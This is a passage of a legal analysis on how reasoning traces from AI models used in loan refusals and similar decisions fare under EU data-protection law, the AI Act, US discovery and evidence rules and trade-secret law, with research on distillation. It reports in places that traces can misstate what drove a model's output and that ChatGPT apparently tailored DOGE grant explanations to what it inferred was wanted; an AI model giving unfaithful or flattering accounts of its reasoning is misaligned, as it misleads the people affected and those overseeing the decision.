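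However, section 37a covers probability values, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. A reasoning model that recommends a refusal without estimating any probability may fall outside the section. The lender would also have difficulty stating the weight of each factor. A traditional scoring formula has fixed weights that the company can look up, but a reasoning model has no single weight for debts, and their importance can vary from one file to the next. The lender would have to estimate their influence by changing the input and rerunning the model.

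### Whether a trace shows what the model "actually applied"

Suppose the Viennese lender answered the applicant's request by sending her the raw trace. It might run to several pages and include calculations that the model later abandoned. That is close to the detailed description of every step that the CJEU considered inadequate. A summary would be easier to read, but she would be relying on a second model's account of the trace.

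The words "actually applied" are a bigger obstacle, because a trace can omit the factor that decided the outcome. If the lender copied the trace into its explanation without checking it, it could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's apparent mistake of describing a procedure that did not produce the result. Nothing in the judgment suggests that an explanation is acceptable just because the system generated it when making the decision.

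The CJEU's own suggestion, telling the person how a change in her data would have changed the result, is a better fit for a reasoning model. It doesn't require anyone to interpret the trace. It does require several runs, because the same file can produce different answers. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model refuses her file $x$, and $x'$ the same file with a different address. The effect of the address is

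$\Delta = p(x) - p(x')$

For example, if the lender ran each version 100 times and the model refused the original in 92 runs and the altered file in 62, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. She would learn that her address matters a great deal, but not whether it made the difference in the run that led to her refusal, since the model would often have refused her anyway.

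The trace is more useful for checking an explanation than for providing one. If the lender says that her debts were the reason but most of the trace is about her neighbourhood, a judge or regulator has grounds to order the reruns. It is less clear that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would require the lender to show them the trace. The judgment requires a company to submit information that it owes the person but considers secret, and a lender could argue that it owes her only an explanation and that the trace is not part of one.

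A data protection authority could also ask the model's provider for the readable trace if the lender had only an encrypted copy. Article 58 of the GDPR, which the CJEU quotes, entitles the authority to all the information it needs for its work, from both the controller and the processor. The controller, here the lender, is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The processor handles data on the controller's behalf and would normally be the model's provider. The authority's staff must keep confidential information secret, so the applicant would not necessarily see the trace herself.

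### The trace as personal data

The applicant might do better to ask for the trace as her personal data than as an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, including data the company generated, whether or not a machine made the decision. In 2023, in a case about the credit agency CRIF, the CJEU held that a copy can mean extracts from documents, or whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise her rights.

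A second Austrian ruling of 11 June 2026 helps show which parts of a trace might qualify. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a man asked a credit bureau for the statistical values it used to calculate his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the bureau had chosen them based on his age and place of residence. A lower court agreed and gave the bureau four weeks to hand them over. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that order. It accepted that the score was personal data, but did not accept that the general economic statistics behind it were, which might be the same for many people. It did not decide whether the bureau had to disclose them under Article 15(1)(h) as part of the logic, because parallel proceedings covered that question.

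The court also repeated that personal data includes opinions about a person, such as that he is a reliable employee, and statements of probability about him, even if they are wrong. By that standard, a line in the trace such as "her employment history looks unstable" would be the applicant's personal data. The lender could black out the average default rate in her district, which would not be her personal data, but would find it harder to withhold a sentence that used this rate to predict her own behaviour.

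This route has an advantage over Article 15(1)(h) because she would not have to show that the trace is faithful. She could ask to see what the model wrote about her and to have errors corrected. But the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, so the lender or the provider could again ask for redactions. Courts would also have to decide whether working text that nobody at the lender read deserves the same treatment as a score the lender used.

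Her position could get worse if the EU changes its definition of personal data. The European Commission has proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A provider that received her file without her name might then argue that the trace was not personal data in its hands, even though the lender knew whose it was.

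According to Reed Smith, the Administrative Court of Düsseldorf held in January 2026 that a company may not erase personal data while a request for access to it remains unanswered. An early request could therefore stop the lender from deleting whatever it holds. It would not recover a trace that the provider had already deleted, and the GDPR has no general rule that companies must keep personal data in case somebody asks for it.

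### The AI Act: an explanation, and logs for the authorities

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on explanations and logs. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision about her on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A lender that relied on such a system would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could do this without showing her the reasoning trace or even reading it.

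Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should therefore matter most when a person really makes the decision with a model's help, which Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR probably doesn't cover. If the Viennese lender could prove that its loan officer had considered the file independently, the applicant could request an explanation under Article 86.

A person seeking an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act would have to wait. After a provisional deal between the EU's legislators in May 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponement also covers Article 6,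 which determines which systems are high-risk.

Article 86 is more naturally read as having no practical effect on credit decisions before December 2027. A claimant could argue that it refers directly to Annex III, and that this list already exists. The argument is weak because Article 6 exempts some of the listed systems if they pose no significant risk, so a listed system is not always high-risk.

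The logging duties are also part of the postponed chapter. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, it lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for credit systems and does not mention a model's reasoning. A provider might choose to log traces because they help to identify risks, but it could probably comply by recording only times, model versions and outcomes.

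Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep them with the records financial law already requires. Authorities can ask to see the logs, but these articles give the applicant no access. Six months is also short for a dispute of this kind. CK, for example, won her first judgment in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced in 2025.

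### Product liability: evidence for people who suffer injury

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives claimants a stronger way to obtain evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who sues for compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can order measures to keep them confidential. It can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

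A defendant that fails to disclose the evidence faces a rebuttable presumption that its product was defective. For example, if a medical AI system recommends a dangerous dose, a patient is hurt, and the provider refuses a court order to disclose the trace, the patient no longer has to prove the defect. She would still have to prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive allows courts to presume causation in some cases, such as when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely.

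This presumption gives providers a good reason to hand over a trace they have, but less reason to save one. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a provider that routinely deleted its traces before any dispute could say it had nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

The directive does not help in a dispute over a loan. It provides compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and its preamble says that purely economic loss or discrimination should not create liability on its own. Patients and accident victims may therefore have the strongest European claim to a trace as evidence, although most current disputes about automated decisions concern credit, benefits and jobs.

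### Credit refusals in the United States

In the original American case, the applicant's main statutory right is to the notice she has already received. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

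The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". This wording is very similar to the CJEU's "actually applied", but the American right is narrower because an applicant may get only a few short phrases, whereas CK was entitled to an account of the procedure.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms could not excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying that the model was too complicated to understand. It also stated that ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form was not enough if that reason didn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew the circulars in 2025, but the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons, including from lenders that use AI.

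A trace could show that a notice was inaccurate. If the notice cites an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but the trace ends with a remark that the ratio is acceptable and the neighbourhood is risky, the lender would need to explain the discrepancy. Regulation B gives the applicant no right to see the trace, though, so she would need to sue and obtain it in discovery, or persuade a regulator to ask for it.

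The regulation's rule on records may be more useful to her than its rule on reasons. For consumer loans, a lender must keep the application and any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, more than four times the AI Act's minimum. If the loan officer read a summary of the trace before refusing her, the rule seems clearly to cover that summary. The raw trace is a harder case because the lender may never have received a readable copy, though she could argue that the lender used the trace because the model used it in reaching the recommendation. The rule applies to creditors and does not plainly require the provider to keep anything.

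### Government agencies and reasons given at the time

If the lender were a federal agency, such as the Department of Agriculture, which lends to farmers, the Administrative Procedure Act would apply. Under the Act, courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, including those the agency failed to explain adequately. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that an agency generally has to defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so it generally couldn't rely on a better explanation that the model generated after the applicant sued.

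A reasoning trace looks promising by this standard because the model writes it before the answer. But Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that an agency's model should also use the evidence accurately, explain its decisions in enough detail that someone could at least in theory reproduce them, and give explanations that match the process it followed. Ping concludes that chain of thought can't yet do this reliably. Models can start a sound line of reasoning and change course at the last moment, and writing out the steps can hide the usual signs that a model has made something up. Officials may also trust a plausible explanation too much to check it.

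Ping mostly discusses ordinary models that users prompt to think step by step. Developers now train models specifically to reason, so some of the evidence is out of date. The objection that a reasoning trace may not match the model's real process still applies to these newer models.

Ping's standard may nevertheless be stricter than the one courts apply to people. Since *United States v. Morgan* in 1941, courts have generally refused to examine an official's mental processes without strong evidence of bad faith. They review the official's stated reasons and whether the record supports them. An agency could argue that the same approach should apply when an official considers a model's recommendation, reaches a decision and writes down the reasons. The court would then not need to know whether the trace was faithful.

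That argument is reasonable if the official actually considered the case. It is much weaker if the official approved hundreds of recommendations a day, because the written reasons would then come from the model and not from any person. An applicant in the second case would have good grounds to ask for the trace and for records of how long the official spent on her file. If the official read the trace before deciding, the applicant could also argue that it belongs in the administrative record, which is the material that the agency considered and the court reviews. The agency might answer that the trace was part of its internal deliberations, which agencies can often keep private.

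## Court orders for the records of language models

If the loan applicant sues in the United States, she can seek the trace through discovery. Litigants have already used discovery to obtain prompts, outputs and chat logs, the records most like a reasoning trace. Her lawyer would have to argue by analogy from those disputes.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs, which could show how the chatbot used their journalism. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs as part of its normal business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted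 but did not withdraw their request for more.

In October, OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million conversations for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only those that matched, which it said would better protect its users' privacy. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. She took users' privacy concerns seriously but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order addressed them well enough.

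District Judge Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. OpenAI argued that she should have chosen the least burdensome method, but he found no authority that required this. OpenAI also relied on a case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps. Stein thought ChatGPT's users had much weaker privacy interests than the people recorded in that case, because the users had given OpenAI their text voluntarily.

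In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, after agreeing with the plaintiffs on how to protect users' identities. Her order, quoted on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, also criticised OpenAI for sending a poorly prepared employee to testify on its behalf. On 9 July the news organisations asked for sanctions. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that they also argued that an OpenAI employee's recent testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims.

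It is unclear whether the logs include hidden reasoning. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes them as prompts and outputs and doesn't mention reasoning traces. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a trace the user never saw is an "output". The applicant's lawyer should avoid that argument by explicitly asking for the raw trace, any summary and any encrypted copy.

The dispute over search terms could also help her. Suppose she asks for the traces of a few thousand other applicants, and the lender offers to search them for words like "race" and produce only the matches. A model could treat minority neighbourhoods badly while writing only about "local default rates", and the search would miss those traces. She could cite the OpenAI orders to ask for the full set. But those orders establish only that a judge may require more than filtered results, and another judge might reasonably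 decide that a search is enough.

### The historian's prompts

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing several oil companies, including one that trades as Shell, over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert witness is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find documents from the companies that she should read. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve", and the companies asked for the prompts. CLF had already told them that nobody had saved the experimental prompts.

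Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the first ruling. On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to produce the prompts because an expert's methodology is open to discovery, and narrowing down the documents was part of hers. CLF cited an agreement that shielded experts' notes and drafts. According to ACEDS, an association for e-discovery specialists, Farrish had previously held that such an agreement "must be quite clear" to block relevant discovery, and he didn't find it obvious that a prompt was a note. CLF also said its expert had used search terms, not prompts, but Kaurov had written about "prompts" in a sworn declaration. According to the law firm Dechert, Farrish told CLF to disclose the prompts or swear that none existed, and warned of sanctions if that statement proved false.

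District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order on 20 November 2026 and added a second reason, which Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 requires expert reports to state the basis for their opinions. Oliver held that this includes the prompts the expert's team used to choose what she read. On that reasoning, CLF should have disclosed the prompts with the report, without waiting for a request. CLF has until 18 December to comply but may have little to hand over, since nobody kept a complete record.

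Mayer Brown had called the precedent for the May order thin. CLF had objected that the only case Farrish cited concerned discovery from ordinary witnesses and documents, not from experts. Oliver's ruling gives the order firmer support, but it is still one trial court's decision, and other judges are free to reject it.

GPT-4o doesn't generate a reasoning trace before it answers, so neither judge had to decide whether to treat a trace like a prompt. If Kaurov had used a reasoning model, the trace would have influenced which documents reached Oreskes, and the companies could have argued that it was part of the basis for her opinions too. CLF might have replied that neither researcher had written the trace or could read all of it.

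The rule about experts doesn't apply to the loan decision, because the lender's model was not a witness. It would apply to any expert who uses a model to prepare evidence for the case, including the applicant's own expert. If that expert reruns her file with a different address, the expert should save every prompt, setting and output from the start, including runs that don't support her claim.

### AI used to prepare a lawsuit

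Courts have been more protective when people use AI to prepare their own cases. The work-product doctrine shields material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), another law firm's note, compares two rulings from June 2026. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court quashed subpoenas to an AI provider for a self-represented man's prompts and outputs. He had likened his use of the tool to making notes on a legal pad. In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, the Texas Business Court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company's principal, who was not a lawyer, but ordered the company to disclose the case materials it had shared with ChatGPT.

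Two federal court decisions on the records of language models, *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, reached opposite results a week apart in 2026, as ComplexDiscovery notes. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), courts are applying existing tests. Judges ask whether someone prepared the material for litigation and kept it confidential, just as they would ask about a memo.

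On those tests, the trace behind the lender's refusal should not be work product, because the model generated it to decide on a loan, before there was a dispute. But if the lender's lawyers reran the applicant's file after receiving her complaint, to assess their client's legal risk, they would have a good claim to keep the new traces private. She could overcome that claim by showing a substantial need for the traces, which would be difficult if her own expert could run the same test. The original trace is therefore more important to her, since the lender may never have to show her any others.

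### The cancelled humanities grants

Plaintiffs in one case have used a model's short stated reasons to challenge decisions about them. In April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, chose which grants to terminate.

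NEH staff had already listed the grants that they thought involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE reviewed the grants they had not listed. He submitted the short description of each one to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a reply of less than 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

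Many of the explanations were poor. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant supporting a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, but its explanation only paraphrased the description and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, with the explanation that it was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

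McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in May 2026 without a trial. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The prompt, the explanations and the officials' testimony helped establish that the officials chose which grants to terminate by relying on a few lines about each project and a vague question, without reading the applications.

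The explanations also helped show who was in charge. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. He emailed Fox that cancelling a grant was unjustified when the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and a colleague rejected his advice. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the explanations, he agreed that several did not make sense.

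The government argued that ChatGPT, not government officials, had decided which grants to cut. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. A lender that blamed its model for a discriminatory refusal could expect a similar answer, although the applicant would rely on a credit statute rather than the Constitution.

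Nobody had to prove that the explanations were faithful. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied them to satisfy what it inferred Fox wanted. The prompt also required ChatGPT to answer yes or no before explaining, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The explanations mattered because Fox copied them into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to terminate grants, which made them evidence of what people had in front of them when they acted.

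By the same reasoning, the loan trace could be much easier to use if the loan officer read it. If the officer read the words "the neighbourhood is risky" in the trace before approving the refusal, the applicant could use them to show what the officer knew and accepted, even if they had no effect on the model's recommendation. If nobody read the trace, it is evidence only about the model, and its faithfulness matters much more.

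### Getting the trace from the lender or the provider

Under Rule 26, a party can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The applicant's own trace should pass fairly easily because it is short, it concerns the exact decision in dispute, and she can't get it any other way. Unreliability would be the lender's best objection, but it usually affects how much weight evidence deserves rather than whether the other side may see it.

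Thousands of other applicants' traces would be harder to get. The OpenAI orders suggest that a request for a large number of records can still succeed if the court can limit the sample and protect people's identities. But a loan trace is full of income figures, employers and addresses, so removing names would not be enough to protect the applicants. Removing the addresses too would destroy the evidence she wanted. The court might have to replace each address with the demographic statistics for its area, or let only her expert see the originals.

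Under Rule 34, a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Control generally includes documents that a party has a legal right to obtain from someone else, and some courts also count those it could obtain in practice. Whether the lender must produce the raw traces may therefore depend on its contract with the provider. If the contract entitles the lender to the traces on request, the applicant can demand that the lender request the ones for her application. If the contract gives the lender only summaries, the lender can argue that it has no control over the raw traces.

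Rule 34 also covers stored data that the responding party can translate into a usable form, but the lender can't do this with an encrypted trace. The applicant should still ask for the encrypted copy. She could use it to identify the exact record she wants from the provider, and the provider might be able to decrypt the lender's copy even after deleting its own.

Her next step would be to subpoena the provider, which is not a party to the case. Rule 45 gives it more protection than the lender has. A court must quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. If a subpoena would reveal a trade secret, the court may quash or modify it, or may instead order disclosure on conditions if she shows a substantial need that she can't otherwise meet without undue hardship and ensures that the provider receives reasonable compensation. *Assini* would not help the provider much, because the man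 in that case was protecting his preparation for a lawsuit. Another obstacle, according to ComplexDiscovery, is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when some service providers may disclose their customers' communications. If the Act covered the provider, the applicant would probably need the lender's consent, and she could ask the court to order the lender to give it.

A court can order a party to disclose a reasoning trace only if the trace still exists. A party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) applies if electronic information is then lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure the harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before it can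 tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable or decide the case against that party.

Suppose the provider deleted the trace 30 days after the refusal and the applicant first complained on day 60. The lender would probably face no sanction under this rule, because it had no reason to expect a lawsuit on day 30. Even if it had broken Regulation B's 25-month record-keeping rule, a court would not automatically treat that as a failure to preserve evidence for this lawsuit. The applicant should therefore write to the lender and the provider as soon as she gets the notice, identify the decision and ask them to keep the trace. The letter would put the lender on notice of a dispute, but it would not necessarily bind the provider, which usually has no duty to preserve evidence for other people's lawsuits until it receives a subpoena.

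She could also ask the court for a preservation order. In the OpenAI litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs broadly from then on, but a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced that order, according to ComplexDiscovery. A request to preserve one trace, or the traces of one lender's refusals, would be much more modest.

### Proving that the model wrote it

Before a trace obtained in discovery can be admitted at trial, the applicant must authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what she says it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace live testimony. An engineer at the provider could certify that its servers recorded this text for this request, at this time, from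 this version of the model. If the lender has only a summary of the trace, the certificate should also cover the separate model that wrote the summary.

The lender might claim that the text is a fake, since anyone can type a plausible trace. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a draft federal rule, Rule 901(c), for such claims. The challenger would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody had fabricated the item with generative AI. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee was holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues. OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot AI deepfakes (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way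 to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). For a trace, comparing the text with the provider's stored copy would be a much better test than looking for signs of forgery.

Hearsay is usually not an obstacle. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, and a model is not a person. Furman reaches the same result for a practical reason: the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A simpler answer is that the applicant would offer "the neighbourhood is risky" to show that the lender's system produced those words about her, not to prove that her neighbourhood is risky.

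A person's statement does not become machine evidence when a model copies it into its reasoning trace. If a trace repeats a former employer's remark that a loan applicant was often late, the lender can't use the trace to prove she was often late unless a hearsay exception covers the remark.

### Proving that it is true

A certificate could prove that the model wrote "her debts are too high" without proving that her debts were high or that they caused the refusal. The applicant's bank records could show whether her debts were high. Proving that they caused the refusal requires evidence about how the model behaves, which will normally have to come from an expert.

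Under Rule 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that it is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. An expert who inferred the cause only from reading the trace would be open to challenge under this rule. Rerunning the file many times, with and without the suspicious passage, would give the expert a method that the other side could test.

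Rule 702 leaves a gap when nobody calls an expert. The lender could have the loan officer print out the trace and present it as proof that the model refused the applicant because of her debts. The officer may not know whether such text is reliable, and the rule does not clearly apply to a witness who only printed it. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, but exempted basic scientific instruments, as Law360 reported.

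Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that such evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give notice before trial.

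The draft's explanatory note would give lenders some reason to keep good records, because it tells judges to consider which records a system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, unless studies establish a low error rate. A fluent trace might look like the missing explanation, so a judge would need to ask for evidence that it reflects how the system actually reached its result.

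Whether Rule 707 applied to the trace would depend on what a party used it to prove. If the applicant offered it only to show what the lender's system wrote, it would not resemble an expert's opinion. If either side offered it as an accurate account of why the model refused her, it would be much closer to one, and that side would probably need an expert.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to publish the new draft for comment until technology experts examined it at the autumn meeting. At that point, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

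For now, judges must apply the existing rules. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A trace poses that danger because it can read like a confession or an alibi. A judge who admits a trace could follow the draft note's suggestion and instruct jurors not to assume that it is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

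## Whether a reasoning trace is a trade secret

Even if a court would admit the trace as evidence, the provider or the lender may try to withhold it as a trade secret. In disputes over older software, judges mostly accepted such claims and moved on to whether the person needed the material. With a trace, they should spend longer on whether it is a trade secret at all. The claim is weak for a single trace but strong for ten thousand. A lending policy that the model quotes in its trace raises separate issues.

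### The American and European tests

The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers "all forms and types" of business and technical information, including compilations (U.S. Code, 2021). The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, divides the rest of the definition into three elements. First, the information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Second, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Third, the information must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

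The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, 2016/943, has three very similar conditions. Its definition also protects the "precise configuration" of information, even if people already know its parts. The preamble excludes trivial information, but suggests that information has commercial value if disclosing it would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. This gives a European lender somewhat more room than an American one to argue that a trace is a trade secret.

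### One trace, many traces and a quoted policy

The provider can easily meet the first two conditions for the applicant's own trace, because it encrypts the raw text and gives customers at most a summary. A lender that ran an open-weight model and let every employee read the traces would find them harder to meet.

The provider would have trouble showing that the trace has the value a trade secret requires. Much of the trace repeats facts that the applicant supplied, and a rival could hardly profit from learning that a model rated her debts as too high. Withholding the trace might save the lender a lot of money if it would help her win her case, but a competitor would gain nothing from that. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg quote a 2021 article by Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, who warn that companies have learned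 to stall demands for disclosure by labelling embarrassing information a trade secret.

A single trace can still contain a valuable passage unrelated to the applicant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting a model's reasoning can reveal information that is missing from the final answer. If the trace quotes the provider's own hidden instructions, those lines might qualify as a trade secret. The provider would then have a reason to redact them, but not to withhold the rest of the trace.

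A collection of ten thousand traces is a much better candidate for trade secret protection than a single trace. American law expressly mentions compilations, and the European wording about configurations fits too. A rival could train a model on the collection, which gives the collection value that no single trace has.

The lending policy is the lender's secret, not the provider's. Suppose the prompt tells the model to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 38% of income unless they have held the same job for six years, and the trace repeats this. The lender may have worked out those numbers from years of losses, and a rival could copy them. The policy would normally stay secret after the lender sends it to the provider if their contract requires the provider to keep it confidential. But the lender can't claim that its practice of considering debts is a secret, since every lender does this and it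 discloses the practice in its own notice.

### How training on traces transfers ability

The provider's strongest argument is distillation. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer collects prompts, obtains a trace and an answer for each from a strong model (the teacher), and trains a weaker model (the student) to predict that text one token at a time. With the prompt x, the trace z and the answer y as before, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

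$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) - \log P_\theta(y \mid x, z)$

This quantity is large when the student gives a low probability to what the teacher wrote. A student trained on answers alone would have only the last term to learn from. The trace adds hundreds or thousands of tokens showing how to break the problem down.

Training a model on reasoning text can improve it much more than training it on answers alone. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 5,000 grade-school maths problems. It solved 0.8% of test problems before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning text from commercial models. The gain was much smaller on harder competition problems, where the score was 11% with answers alone and between 12% and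 16% with reasoning text. Part of the gain on the grade-school problems may come from the model learning to write out its working.

Two other experiments suggest that the exact wording matters. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), student models trained on raw traces beat those trained on shortened ones in every setup, for example by 86.6% to 83.4% with one pair of models. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries in coding and defensive security. A provider therefore loses more by releasing a raw trace than by releasing a summary. Allouah and colleagues found that summaries still transfer some ability, so releasing one instead would not eliminate the risk.

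*TraceForge* (2026) weakens the case for secrecy. It kept a teacher model's questions and answers but replaced its reasoning traces with new ones, generated without any text from Claude or OpenAI's models. Student models trained on the replacements scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than those trained on the teacher's own traces. If rivals can routinely make good substitutes, the original traces are worth less as secrets. Both the American and the European rules also allow competitors to discover a secret independently.

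### How many traces it takes

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and obtained a reasoning trace for each from a Google Gemini model. They then trained an open model with 32 billion weights on different selections of these questions and traces, and tested each version on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

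| Traces used for training | How the researchers chose them | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | At random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 | For variety of subject only | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | For quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% |
| About 59,000 | All of them | 53.3% |

The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so small differences in score mean little. But a thousand well-chosen traces did almost as well as the full set, and training on them took only 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. Nearly half of the chosen traces reached a wrong answer and still helped. A comparable model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, so larger collections may still have an advantage.

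*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples. A model trained on 817 worked solutions scored 57.1% on the AIME, compared with 6.5% for earlier models trained in a similar way on about a hundred times as much data. Both teams think so few examples can be enough because the student already has the relevant knowledge from its original training, and the examples activate it. If they are right, the traces transfer less of the teacher's knowledge than the scores suggest.

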